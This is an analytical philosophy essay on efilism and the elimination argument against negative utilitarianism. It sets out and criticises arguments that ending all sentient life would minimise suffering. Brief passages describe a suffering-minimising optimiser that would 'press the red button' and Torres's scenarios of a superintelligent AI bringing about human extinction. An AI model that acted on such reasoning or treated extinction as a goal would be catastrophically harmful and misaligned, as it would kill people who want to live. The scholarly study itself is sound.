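# Efilism and the argument for ending all sentient life to end suffering

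## What is being claimed, and in what terms?

Efilism is the view that all sentient life, human and animal, should come to an end, by force if need be, because beings that can feel will suffer. The name is "life" spelled backwards, and the movement that uses it grew up around online videos rather than philosophy journals. The reasoning is older than the movement. If suffering is the only thing that matters morally, and only sentient beings can suffer, then a world with no sentient beings seems to be as good as a world can get. Efilists accept this conclusion, while many philosophers who draw the same inference treat it as a reason to reject one of the premises.

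Efilists and their critics often use a thought experiment called the red button to argue about whether ending all sentient life would be right. Pressing the button would do this instantly and painlessly, with no warning and nobody left to grieve. The same moral question arises for any agent with the power to do what the button does. Some versions of the button remove only people, while others remove the whole planet or the universe. A milder version, the blue button, would make people infertile without their permission but kill nobody.

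The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, discusses much the same choice, which it calls a "cessation button". It cautions that thought experiments of this kind often rest on a "radical assumption of 'all else being equal'". Anyone who imagines pressing the button has already assumed that the attempt works, that no panic comes before it and that nobody fights back. The organisation also proposes a reversal test, meant to correct for bias in how people react. In one version of such a test, someone who recoils from emptying an inhabited world asks whether they would fill an empty one with the same lives, including the famine and torture. A person who refuses to do either may simply be attached to whatever already exists. Or they may think that existing beings have claims which merely possible beings lack, in which case the two refusals are consistent.

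### The basic vocabulary

A sentient being is one that can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. A dog with a burnt paw is sentient, but a thermostat that registers the same heat is not, as far as anyone has reason to believe. Suffering is experience that feels bad, such as a migraine or the terror of an animal in a trap. Damage that nobody feels is not suffering, so a felled tree does not suffer unless trees turn out to be sentient.

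An optimiser is an agent that chooses whatever action scores best on a fixed goal. A route planner set to find the shortest road will send a driver down a farm track to save forty metres, because its goal doesn't include comfort. Pressing the red button, which would end all sentient life, is a natural choice for an optimiser whose only goal is to minimise suffering.

Two moral theories differ on whether that is the right goal. Negative utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that leaves the least total suffering, while classical utilitarians hold that it is the one that leaves the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Suppose happiness and suffering could be measured, and policy A leaves a society with 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, while policy B leaves it with 20 of happiness and 10 of suffering. A classical utilitarian picks A, because its total is 70 and B's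 is 10. A negative utilitarian picks B, because it leaves less suffering. An empty world has no happiness or suffering, so a classical utilitarian ranks it below both policies and a negative utilitarian ranks it above both.

That is strong negative utilitarianism, which Knutsson (2019) describes as the theory whose only prescription is to minimise suffering or negative well-being. Weaker versions also count happiness but give suffering extra weight, and whether they favour an empty world depends on how much weight they add. Even a classical utilitarian would prefer the empty world if total suffering exceeded total happiness.

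The best-known objection to the strong form is that a negative utilitarian who had the chance would have to kill everyone, that doing so would be wrong, and that the theory is therefore implausible. Knutsson calls this the world destruction argument, or the elimination argument for short, and an efilist can accept its first step.

### Four positions that people confuse

Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, trace part of utilitarianism's poor reputation to its link with a duty to end humankind. They also think that antinatalists are now divided, to a considerable degree, over ending sentient life, so each view needs to be attributed carefully.

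Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong, or bad, to bring sentient beings into existence, but the word is also used more loosely. Häyry and Sukenick point out that two French dictionaries define an antinatalist as someone who aims to lower or limit the birth rate, which would include many government planners. Academic writers usually mean something much stronger. Morioka (2021), in *What Is Antinatalism?*, dates the current sense to 2006, when two books appeared that rejected all procreation, one of them by the philosopher David Benatar.

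The phrase "wrong, or bad" in the definition combines two different claims. Only a moral agent can do wrong, and a deer that breeds is not a moral agent. If antinatalism is a claim about wrongdoing, it applies only to human parents and livestock breeders. But if it means that coming into existence is bad for the one who does, it also applies to the fawn, which raises the question of whether somebody should intervene.

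*Better to Return Whence We Came* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2022) defines promortalism as the view that it is better to cease to exist. The view appears in the literature largely as an accusation against antinatalists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the objections to antinatalism, as a view that antinatalists might be committed to. Benatar denies that he is committed to it. Promortalism is also a claim about value, and does not give anyone permission to kill other people. Even if an operation would make a patient better off, a surgeon may not perform it against the patient's will.

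Extinctionism is the view that it would be better if a species, or all sentient life, no longer existed. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives the example of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, an environmental group whose supporters want humans to die out by no longer having children. They reject any method that would cause suffering or cut lives short. According to Torres, almost no extinctionists have argued for killing everyone, though a few radical environmentalists have.

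Unlike nearly all of these people, efilists both apply their argument to every sentient being and do not rule out force.

| Position | What its holders judge bad | Which beings it covers | Do its holders permit killing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antinatalism | Bringing a sentient being into existence | Humans in some versions, all sentient beings in others | No; the view concerns the start of lives |
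| Promortalism | Going on living, compared with death | Beings that already exist | Not on the strength of this view alone |
| Extinctionism | The continued existence of a species, or of all sentient life | Usually humans, sometimes everything sentient | Mostly no, with a few exceptions |
| Efilism | The existence of sentient life, because of the suffering in it | All sentient beings | Yes, if nothing else will end it |

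A person can hold one of these views without the others. Some antinatalists object to births only for now, or only for some parents, and do not want humankind to die out. Häyry and Sukenick, who argue that an antinatalist ought to face the fact that humankind ends if nobody has children, would rather call them selective pronatalists. An efilist need not be a promortalist about every individual. They can grant that a contented thirty-year-old would lose a great deal by dying and still press the button, because they are concerned with the total amount of suffering.

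### Going extinct and being extinct

"Would extinction be bad?" is two questions, which Torres separates most clearly. Going extinct is the process of dying out, and being extinct is the state that follows. The difference is roughly that between dying and being dead. A person may dread the pain of dying and feel nothing about no longer existing, or may dread both. Nearly everyone, including most of those who would welcome a world without humans, agrees that going extinct would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will.

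Past that point, Torres sorts opinions into three families. Equivalence theorists think extinction is bad only insofar as the process of going extinct is bad. On their view, extinction raises no moral problem of its own, and the word just marks the largest death toll a catastrophe could have. Further-loss theorists think that being extinct is also bad, because of everything that will now never happen. These losses include art, unfinished science and the only known creatures who can act for moral reasons, but above all future people. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant population, with lifetimes of a century, some 500 trillion people could still be born. Classical utilitarians belong in this family if they count the happiness of people who do not yet exist. Pro-extinctionists, the third family, think that being extinct would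 be better than carrying on.

A graph of how bad things are as deaths mount during a week-long catastrophe shows how these views differ. For nearly everyone, the line climbs until the last person dies. It then goes flat for the equivalence theorist, jumps for the further-loss theorist, and turns down for the pro-extinctionist. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the jump would be large, with a far greater difference in badness between 99% and 100% of humanity dying than between peace and 99% dying.

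Torres applies these views to several scenarios in which an artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, brings about human extinction. In the gentlest, the AI uses honest argument to persuade everyone not to have children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection, and most pro-extinctionists would be delighted. Further-loss theorists would see a colossal tragedy even though nobody was forced. As early as 1874, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

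If the machine instead kills everyone violently, all three camps condemn it, but for different reasons. The equivalence theorist thinks it is terrible entirely because of the suffering and the eight billion shortened lives. Many further-loss theorists would consider those deaths much the smaller part of the disaster. Most pro-extinctionists would want to prevent the killing, but would still think the world was better after it than before.

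The red button fits neither description, since it is painless but nobody has agreed to it. Torres does consider an instantaneous, painless end, and equivalence theorists disagree about it because they disagree about whether death harms the person who dies. Followers of Epicurus hold that it doesn't, because there is no longer anyone to harm, so they would have little objection to the button. Their opponents hold that death harms people by taking away the life they would have had, so they would consider the button a catastrophe even though it is painless. Many pro-extinctionists would also refuse to press it, since they reject any method that cuts lives short or overrides people's choices.

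Even a voluntary ending could be hard on the last generations, who could not console themselves that the world would go on. Benatar thinks their lives might be so miserable that creating a few more people to ease the decline could be justified. He also distinguishes dying-extinction, in which nobody reproduces, from killing-extinction, in which someone kills everyone, and accepts only the first. This is not quite the same as distinguishing voluntary from forced extinction, because the blue button would cause a dying-extinction that nobody chose.

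All of this concerns humans, who can choose extinction by deciding to stop having children. Ending all sentient life would also include animals such as deer and herring, which cannot make that choice, so somebody would have to impose extinction on them. Efilists therefore cannot insist on consent from everyone affected, as extinctionists who care only about humans can, and much of the hostility between the two groups comes from this difference.

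### Better, permitted, possible

Most arguments about pressing a button to end all sentient life conflate three questions: whether a world without sentient life would be better, whether anyone is morally permitted to bring it about, and whether anyone is able to.

Someone can believe that a world without sentient life would be better without believing that it would be good. Torres quotes Knutsson as writing that he "would not say that an empty world would be good", though Knutsson also holds that it is the best possible world. These views are consistent if every inhabited world is worse than nothing.

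Judging an empty world better also doesn't settle what anyone may do. The philosopher Roger Crisp has imagined an asteroid on course to wipe out all life on Earth, and a button that would deflect it. The Mises Institute's *Anti-life Ethics*, a hostile account of his article, reports that Crisp is unsure whether one should press the button, because the end of sentient life might be a good thing. Not pressing Crisp's button lets sentient life end, whereas pressing the red button ends it, though the empty Earth afterwards could be exactly the same. Many people would see a large moral difference between the two. Someone could also think the empty Earth better and still feel bound to deflect the asteroid, because billions of people want to live. A strong negative utilitarian can't accept either view. If the right act is simply the one that leaves the least suffering, then deciding which world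 is better also decides what to do, and permission is not a separate question. Anyone who thinks an empty world would be better but refuses to press the red button has to reject that view of the right act.

The thought experiment stipulates that the button works, so it leaves out the question of whether anyone could end all sentient life. A real attempt might fail, leave survivors, start a war or miss sentient beings elsewhere in the universe. Torres describes the views of Eduard von Hartmann, a nineteenth-century German pessimist who thought existence so full of suffering that people should seek a permanent end to life everywhere in the universe. Hartmann never named a means, and he admitted that human knowledge was far too imperfect even to picture how the process would finish. In the meantime, he recommended getting on with science and civilisation.

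## How does minimising suffering lead to ending all sentient life?

Hartmann thought that people should work towards an end to all life. Most of the philosophers who gave the argument its modern form did not want this. They used the argument to show that a moral theory was flawed, and one of the earliest used it against his own theory.

### From Popper's notes to the ruler's weapon

The theory grew out of some remarks by the philosopher Karl Popper in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wrote that suffering "makes a direct moral appeal for help", whereas we face no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well (reproduced on the web page *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*). He also rejected the idea that degrees of pain are just negative degrees of pleasure, so that enough of one cancels the other (quoted in Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, 2013).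 He especially objected to treating one person's pleasure as making up for another's pain. He proposed seeking the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

Popper was writing about governments. NPTEL's *Economic and utilitarian theories*, a set of Indian course notes, quotes his worry that the greatest happiness principle could easily become an excuse for a benevolent dictatorship. He wanted public policy to fight avoidable misery and to leave the increase of happiness mainly to private initiative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he also wanted reformers to change one institution at a time, watch what happens and correct their mistakes, which nobody can do with the end of all life. Relieving suffering was also only one of three principles he proposed, along with tolerating the tolerant and resisting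 tyranny.

Ingemar Hedenius, a Swedish philosopher and public debater, reached the drastic conclusion by another road in 1955. Petersson (2009), in *Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi*, sets out his steps. Hedenius held that an act is a person's duty if and only if it has better effects than anything else the person could do. He was no negative utilitarian, since he counted friendship, love, freedom and beauty as good in themselves. But he also accepted what he called the norm of the weight of evil, which holds that some evils are so terrible that no quantity of good can make up for them. One of his examples was a child tormented to death. Such things happen, so human life as a whole is bad, even if many individual lives are mostly good. Hedenius added that anyone who can abolish something bad ought to do so, provided the rest of the universe doesn't get worse as a result, and that a universe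 without people would be neutral in value. It follows that anyone able to kill all of humanity very quickly should do it. (The speed matters because a slow process would bring suffering of its own.)

Hedenius found it hard to imagine anything more unreasonable than a duty to blow up himself, his family and everyone else. He would not give up his pessimism, so he looked for another premise to change. He considered declaring human life sacred but decided against it because he thought murdering Hitler would have been good. In 1955 he chose instead to give much less weight to the good and evil of the past than to those of the present. Each generation would then judge life mainly by its own circumstances. Later generations might judge it more kindly, and nobody today would have the right to make today's judgement final.

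Bergström (1978), in *The consequences of pessimism*, was unconvinced, and he quotes Hedenius admitting that none of his own solutions fully convinced him either. Hedenius had argued that life is bad by an impartial standard that isn't tied to any era. If he was right, a future generation that disagrees is mistaken. Counting past suffering for less also makes no difference to what anyone should do, because that suffering is the same whatever anyone does now and so adds an equal amount to every option.

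In a 1982 reply to Bergström, Hedenius settled on a blunter position, refusing to let anyone apply the rule about abolishing bad things to life as a whole. He argued that people cannot endure the consistent application of such rules, and that abstract principles have to give way when they conflict with what we can accept ethically. He was openly treating the horror of the conclusion as evidence against the premises. An efilist who doesn't feel that horror, or who feels it but distrusts it, has no reason to accept the exception.

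Philosophers usually cite R. N. Smart's (1958) version of this argument. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, he imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive is bound to suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is certain to reduce suffering. A ruler whose only principle is to minimise suffering would therefore have a duty to use it. Smart called this ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and thought everyone would regard the act as wicked. He raised the same objection about killing individuals. If only suffering matters, a painless death benefits the victim, and the only grounds for objecting are side effects such as grief, a family's lost income and public disorder.

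Smart conceded that his example didn't quite work against Popper, since a ruler who kills everybody is presumably intolerant or tyrannical. He answered first that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and a ruler who blows up the world leaves no long run in which misery could occur. His second answer was that, if the ban on tyranny is an independent principle, it conflicts with minimising suffering, and a person who takes minimising suffering seriously should give that priority. The second answer assumes too much, because someone who holds three principles isn't committed to letting one of them override the others whenever they conflict. Smart's brother, the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1989), in a chapter also called *Negative utilitarianism*, thought that charitable readers should not take Popper for a negative utilitarian in this sense.

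Several reference works, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credit Popper with the name "negative utilitarianism". Ord credits R. N. Smart, whose article introduced the term. The pure form of the theory is arguably Smart's too, because he arrived at it by taking one of Popper's three principles and setting aside the other two.

### The argument in four premises

Hedenius and R. N. Smart both had humanity in mind, although Smart remarked in passing that the world-exploder would have to count as a saviour of the animals too. Stretched to cover all sentient life and set out in full, the argument has four premises:

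1. Only suffering counts. Happiness, knowledge, beauty and life itself have no weight of their own.
2. Suffering adds up impartially. An hour of a given pain counts the same whoever feels it and whenever they feel it.
3. No rule limits the means. The right act is whichever available act leaves the smallest sum of suffering, even if it involves killing or coercion.
4. A complete and lasting end to sentient life is available, and bringing it about would involve less suffering than any alternative.

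If only suffering counts and it adds up impartially, how bad an act's outcome is depends only on the total suffering that will occur if the act is done, across every being and every later moment. If no rule limits the means, an act is right exactly when no other available act would result in less suffering. So if ending all sentient life would result in less suffering than every alternative, it is the right act and all the others are wrong.

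Someone might think that ending life has the lowest S because suffering stays at zero once the last sentient being has gone. The total is then only the suffering caused by the process of ending life, k. If the world would otherwise produce s units of suffering a year for T years, ending life leaves less suffering than carrying on whenever k is smaller than s × T. As the future gets longer, s × T grows but k doesn't. Even if the process caused as much suffering as the world now produces in a century, the total would still be lower than in any future that lasted longer than a century at today's rate. R. N. Smart made his weapon painless to keep the example simple, but the argument doesn't require this if the future is long enough.

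Each premise can be dropped, with different results.

If happiness also counts, ending life destroys something valuable, so the argument works only if future suffering outweighs future happiness. That could be because there is more suffering or because suffering deserves more weight. Hedenius held the second view. He valued symphonies but thought that no number of them could make up for the worst things in life. The argument therefore doesn't need the claim that only suffering counts, as long as some suffering takes priority over any amount of good.

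The argument doesn't always need the premise about impartial addition. R. N. Smart's weapon is painless, so using it would increase nobody's suffering and reduce nearly everybody's. A ruler who cared only about suffering would favour using it even if he cared much more about his compatriots' suffering than about foreigners'. He wouldn't need to consider future generations either, because the weapon would spare people now alive the toothaches and illnesses ahead of them.

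Impartiality matters if ending life would itself cause suffering, because some people would then suffer so that others, most of them not yet born, could avoid greater suffering. Someone could object if they deny that one person's relief can justify another person's pain, or if they care less about distant times. If an agent discounts suffering by 3% a year, suffering a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as the same suffering today. An endless future at today's rate of suffering then adds up to only about 33 years' worth. On these terms, ending life would not be justified if the process caused more suffering than that, however long life might otherwise have lasted.

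A rule about means, such as a ban on killing people who haven't agreed to die, blocks the argument even if its premises about value are true. Popper's ban on tyranny would have the same effect if its justification doesn't depend on reducing suffering. But a strong negative utilitarian can defend such a rule only as a way of reducing suffering, so for them it has no force when breaking it would reduce suffering more.

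The last premise is the only one that depends on facts about the world, such as whether an attempt would work. It is false if even one available option would leave less suffering than ending all life. If using medicine to abolish suffering would cause 3 units of suffering in the process and ending all life would cause 5, a strict negative utilitarian would have to keep everyone alive.

Bergström found that Hedenius had not supplied this premise. Hedenius's pessimism was a judgment about the whole of human life, past and future together, and much of the evil that persuaded him had already happened. People can't undo the past. At most they can cut history short, which helps only if the part they cut off would have been bad. Bergström pointed out that even if the future will in fact contain more evil than good, this isn't enough to justify ending it, because people might be able to change course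 and make the future good, in which case they should do that instead.

Bergström thought only a fatalist might reach this conclusion, meaning someone who believes that human lives always or nearly always contain more evil than good and that nothing can be done about it. The fatalist must also assume that one should always act for the best consequences, and that humanity's survival doesn't do enough good elsewhere to make up for its own misery. If death harms those who die, the fatalist might conclude only that people should stop having children. To justify killing, they would also have to assume that people won't stop voluntarily and that no law could make them. Bergström considered this fatalism much harder to believe than milder kinds of pessimism, which have no such alarming implications.

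### Continue, end or replace

The argument is usually presented as a choice between letting life go on and ending it. Adding a third option, "Replace everyone", which means killing all existing sentient beings and creating others in their place, changes what the argument seems to show about negative utilitarianism. The table below uses arbitrary units and covers everything from now on. The suffering column includes any suffering the killing causes.

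| Option | Future happiness | Future suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Let life continue | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| End all sentient life | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Replace everyone | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 |

A negative utilitarian looks only at the suffering column and concludes that the right act is to end all life, which has the lowest figure, 5. A classical utilitarian looks at the last column and concludes that the right act is to replace everyone, which has the highest figure, 1,600. Both acts would kill every existing being. Both utilitarians rank letting life continue second and the other's preferred act last.

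Which theory favours killing everyone depends on the options in the example. If replacing people is not an option, the classical utilitarian lets everyone live and only the negative utilitarian kills, which is the familiar objection to negative utilitarianism. If replacement is possible but ending all life is not, the negative utilitarian leaves people alone, because that means 200 units of suffering rather than 400, while the classical utilitarian kills everyone to replace them with happier successors.

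A compromise between the theories can still favour killing everyone. Suppose someone counts happiness at face value but multiplies suffering by a weight w. Continuing is then worth 1,000 − 200w, ending is worth −5w, and replacing is worth 2,000 − 400w. Replacement scores highest if w is below 5, and ending all life scores highest if w is above about 5.13. Leaving everyone alive scores highest only between those values. That range is narrow because of the particular numbers, and other figures would widen it or eliminate it. But the example shows that giving extra weight to suffering does not by itself rule out killing everyone, and may only change the reason for doing so.

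### Is classical utilitarianism any better placed?

Knutsson builds his defence of negative utilitarianism on comparisons like this one. He is replying to critics who use the elimination argument against negative utilitarianism while favouring classical utilitarianism (which he calls traditional utilitarianism) or something close to it. He claims that they aren't entitled to use the argument this way, because arguments at least as persuasive count against their own theory.

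He starts by stating each theory as a criterion of rightness, under which an act is right if and only if no other available act has a better total. One theory totals suffering alone, and the other totals happiness minus suffering. Neither criterion mentions killing, and it makes no difference under either whose well-being makes up the total. If two acts tie for the best total, both are right.

Knutsson then collects five cases from the literature, two of them aimed at negative utilitarianism:

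- *Elimination*. Someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth. This is the case that Hedenius and R. N. Smart described.
- *Paradise with Suffering*. The world has become a paradise but will still contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief, and someone can kill everyone in it instantly and painlessly. The case comes from Pearce (2005), in *The Pinprick Argument*, whose title names about the smallest pain that could make the difference.

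The other three are aimed at classical utilitarianism:

- *Traditional Utilitarian Elimination*. If sentient life goes on, future suffering will exceed future happiness, and someone can painlessly kill everyone.
- *Suboptimal Earth*. Someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines, so that the total of well-being comes out higher, possibly only slightly.
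- *Suboptimal Paradise*. The world has become a paradise with no suffering at all, and someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total.

In each case, the theory being criticised implies that the killing would be right, but in the paradise with a pinprick, the killing has to be completely painless. If it caused 5 units of suffering, as in the table, and the paradise had only 1 unit left, a negative utilitarian would not destroy the paradise.

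Classical utilitarians have tended not to worry much about the case where suffering exceeds happiness. J. J. C. Smart wrote that a classical utilitarian could be a world-exploder only by sharing the pessimism of the nineteenth-century philosopher Schopenhauer, who thought that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy. Knutsson replies that such pessimism isn't required, because total future suffering could exceed total future happiness even if everyone alive today were happy on balance.

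He also thinks the total already looks bad once animals are counted. He cites two experts, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields, who scored the lifetime welfare of American farm animals from −10 to 10. Both put caged laying hens far below zero, Norwood at −8 and Shields at −7, but they disagreed about chickens raised for meat, which Norwood scored at 3 and Shields at −8. Knutsson describes the scores as judgement calls and thinks Norwood's are too optimistic. If experts can be 11 points apart on one of the most numerous farm animals, a classical utilitarian can't be very sure whether the world's total is above or below zero.

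The replacement cases are central to the reply, but the idea is older. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had already rejected total utilitarianism, partly because of what he called the Replacement Argument. This argument is meant to show that a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people, who would not otherwise have lived, replace them. Total utilitarianism permits the killing in that case because both outcomes are equally good, and would require it if the replacements were a little happier. According to Knutsson, academic writers have barely mentioned this argument since 1984 but have kept citing the elimination argument against negative utilitarianism.

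Classical utilitarians might answer that their theory at least demands killing in fewer situations. Knutsson points out that each theory demands killing only in some situations, and that in some of these only the classical theory does. The replacement option in the table is an example, since it doubles the suffering. Nobody has said how to count the situations to determine which theory demands killing in more of them.

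Another answer is that being replaced might not be so terrible. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of wiser and happier beings replacing humans, and pictures a night sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot. As Knutsson notes, Tännsjö may well have a slow and peaceful handover in mind. But if describing the future can make killing everyone seem more acceptable, negative utilitarians can do the same by describing the future torture that it would prevent.

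Knutsson thinks that negative utilitarians have the stronger position in this exchange, because killing to prevent something bad seems less objectionable than killing to create something good. People put down badly injured animals to end their suffering, and police officers shoot gunmen to protect bystanders, but hardly anyone thinks that a person may kill so that somebody new can be happy. The contrast is real, but his examples don't carry over well to killing everyone, because the animal is killed to end its own pain and the gunman is killed because he is the threat. Most of those killed in an elimination would be neither in agony nor threatening anybody, and many would die for the sake of strangers who don't exist yet.

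A standard utilitarian response to results like these is to separate what makes an act right from how people should make decisions. Someone who keeps to a firm rule against killing will usually do more good than someone who calculates each time, so a good utilitarian should adopt the rule and stop calculating. Knutsson thinks this doesn't answer the objection to either theory. The criterion of rightness is unchanged, so killing everyone could still be the right act, even if a well-trained person would not do it. The best habits also differ from person to person. If killing everyone would ever be best, it would probably be best for at least one person, perhaps a president, to be ready to do it. And a decision that affects the whole future surely calls for calculation if any decision does.

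The remaining reply is that killing everyone would never be the best act in real life. Knutsson finds considerations on both sides for each theory and no clear advantage for either. He concludes that elimination arguments give no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism. He expects the same to hold for prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

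### What parity proves

Knutsson's strongest point is about why killing everyone would be wicked. R. N. Smart suggested that an ordinary utilitarian could explain the wickedness by the enjoyment that would be lost. But in the replacement cases, that enjoyment is more than replaced, and the killing still seems wicked to most people. Lost happiness therefore can't be all that makes it wrong, and a theory that counts happiness as well as suffering doesn't explain the rest.

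The comparison is less even for anyone who objects to an empty world as well as to the killing. Knutsson deliberately sets that objection aside. He treats the elimination argument as an argument about violence, which is fair to many who have made it. Ord, for instance, stresses that a negative utilitarian would support destroying the world even by violent means. But a critic could make the argument without violence. If everyone peacefully agreed to have no more children, a further-loss theorist would still regret the loss of the world that could have existed, but would have no such complaint about a world full of happy successors. This critic therefore has an additional objection to negative utilitarianism that does not apply to its rival.

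Knutsson lists the suffering-free paradise as a problem for classical utilitarianism, which requires killing the inhabitants if their successors would be slightly better off. The case is also awkward for negative utilitarianism. Under that theory, all options that involve no suffering tie for best, and any option that ties for best is right, so the theory permits killing the inhabitants painlessly. It even permits killing them all without replacing them, which classical utilitarianism would forbid. Negative utilitarians could try to avoid this by using happiness to break ties, but suffering would then no longer be the only thing that counts.

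Even if the elimination argument counted equally against classical and negative utilitarianism, that would show only that a critic can't use it to choose the classical theory over the negative one. Both theories may still be wrong, since both recommend killing everyone. Knutsson's claim is only about how the two theories compare, although he also finds the classical theory's implications more objectionable. Someone who rejects both theories, perhaps because they think people have a right not to be killed, can accept his comparison and still regard the world-exploder as a murderer.

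The efilist gains little from it either. Negative and classical utilitarians disagree about whether happiness counts, but both add up well-being impartially across beings and accept no rule limiting the means, so both views might require destroying the world. Knutsson shows that valuing other things too doesn't remove this problem. He imagines a theory that values beauty as well as well-being and also requires people to be courageous. Its followers might still have to destroy the world if they could do it courageously and replace it with a more beautiful one. Adding more goods to the sum wouldn't give such a theory a reason not to kill people who want to live.

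## Does suffering outweigh everything good in life?

The argument for ending all sentient life begins with the premise that only suffering counts, which few people believe. Hedenius didn't believe it either, but he still reached the same conclusion because he thought some evils were too terrible for any good to make up for. Anyone who objects that happiness matters too therefore has to say how much it matters and which kinds of suffering it can outweigh.

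### Four ways of putting suffering first

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord sorts negative utilitarians into four groups by how much weight they give to happiness. Strong negative utilitarians, whom Ord calls absolute, give it none. Lexical negative utilitarians think happiness is good but that no amount of it can make up for any suffering, even a pinprick. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Similarly, lexical negative utilitarians think happiness matters only when two outcomes contain equal suffering.

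Lexical-threshold negative utilitarians think that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond some point. They can agree that a good holiday is worth a sunburn, but think that nothing is worth the torture of a child. Weighted negative utilitarians (Ord's "weak" group) think that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but that suffering counts for more, perhaps ten times more.

The three-option example shows which of them would end all life. In the example, happiness is 1,000 and suffering is 200 if life continues, 0 and 5 if life ends, and 2,000 and 400 if everyone is replaced.

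| Version | Can happiness make up for suffering? | Is ending all life the best option? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | No; happiness has no weight | Yes, because 5 is the smallest amount of suffering |
| Lexical | No; happiness only breaks ties | Yes, for the same reason |
| Lexical-threshold | Only for suffering below the threshold | Yes, if both other options involve suffering beyond the threshold and ending life does not |
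| Weighted | Yes, if there is enough of it | Yes, if suffering weighs more than about 5.13 times as much as happiness |

The figure of 5.13 comes from dividing the happiness that ending life would destroy (1,000) by the suffering it would prevent (195). At a weight of 5 on suffering, carrying on scores 0 and ending life scores −25. At a weight of 6, carrying on scores −200 and ending life scores −30.

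If ending life would cause 150 units of suffering, it would prevent only a net 50, and the weight on suffering would have to be above 20. If it would cause 200 or more, no weight would be high enough. Weighted negative utilitarians therefore can't tell whether they favour ending all life until they have some idea of how much happiness and suffering the future holds.

### Is happiness just the absence of a problem?

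One way to defend the priority of suffering is to deny that anything in life has positive value that could outweigh it. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, takes this approach to preferences. He assumes that the value of a world depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He then argues that having a satisfied preference and having no preference at all are equally good, a doctrine he calls antifrustrationism.

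Suppose a hypnotist gives a man a craving for liquorice and then hands him a piece. The man gets what he wants, but it's hard to see how he is better off than if the hypnotist had left him alone. If all satisfied preferences are like this, a satisfied preference is worth zero, a frustrated one is worth less than zero, and nothing has positive value. A woman who gets everything she wants except a seat on one crowded train would then have a life slightly worse than no life. A world where everyone got everything they wanted would be only as good as an empty one, and every other inhabited world would be worse.

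Antifrustrationism counts more directly against creating people than in favour of killing them. Most people want to go on living, and killing them would frustrate that preference along with all their plans, whereas a child who never exists has no preferences to frustrate. But someone who simply adds up frustrations could still favour killing, if they decided that the frustrations of everyone yet to be born outweigh those of everyone now alive.

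The liquorice case is persuasive because the craving is pointless and the hypnotist planted it. The same reasoning is less persuasive for a love of music, which many people are glad to have. They don't think of a concert as repairing a defect they would have been better off without.

Knutsson's draft *Undisturbedness as the Hedonic Ceiling* (2022) similarly defends the idea that no experience feels better than a completely undisturbed one. Epicurus held something like this, and Schopenhauer thought that pleasure was only relief from pain. Knutsson means much more by "undisturbed" than freedom from pain. He takes 52 unpleasant feelings, such as ache and vexation, from an encyclopedia entry on hedonism and adds dozens more, including impatience, loneliness and the feeling that anything at all ought to be better than it is.

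Knutsson thinks that how good people feel depends only on how much disturbance they feel. People who seem to be seeking pleasure may be trying to escape boredom, frustration or unpleasant desires. He also says he understands how an experience can be flawed, but not how one could be better than flawless.

The usual objection is a counterexample. The philosopher Tim O'Keefe imagines being full, warm and hydrated when someone offers him a small chocolate, which he greatly enjoys. It seems obvious that he feels better than before. Knutsson replies that someone in that state may still be bored, tired or faintly worried, so the chocolate may only have reduced a disturbance. Vinding (2022), in *A phenomenological argument against a positive counterpart to suffering*, describes this as a common line of argument, which holds that people who think they feel neutral are really subtly bothered, and that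 what they call pleasure is relief from this.

If defenders of this claim can always describe a pleasant experience as relief from a disturbance that nobody had noticed, the claim is hard to refute but also hard to confirm. Knutsson is only trying to show that the question is open. Even if he is right about how experiences feel, it doesn't follow that only suffering counts, and he says he isn't claiming that no experience is *better* than an undisturbed one. Someone who values knowledge or friendship for its own sake could agree with him and still think an empty world would be a great loss.

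### A threshold from two premises

Most people don't want to deny that happiness is good. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that they may have trouble avoiding a lexical threshold anyway. He derives one from two premises that many people find plausible, though he doesn't claim that the result is true. Both are about whole lives, some of them worth living and some not:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
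2. Adding good lives to a population makes things worse if enough lives that are not worth living come with them. This holds however many good lives there are and however good they are, and even if each of the bad lives is only just not worth living.

The first premise is that the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion is false. The philosopher Tim Mulgan illustrated this conclusion with ten billion people who live long lives of unbroken agony. If the conclusion is true, a large enough population whose lives fall just short of being worth living would be even worse. Many people refuse to believe that any amount of mild dreariness could be worse than that agony.

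Mogensen also assumes three principles about ranking populations. The first is that, of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other. The second is that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The third is that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better.

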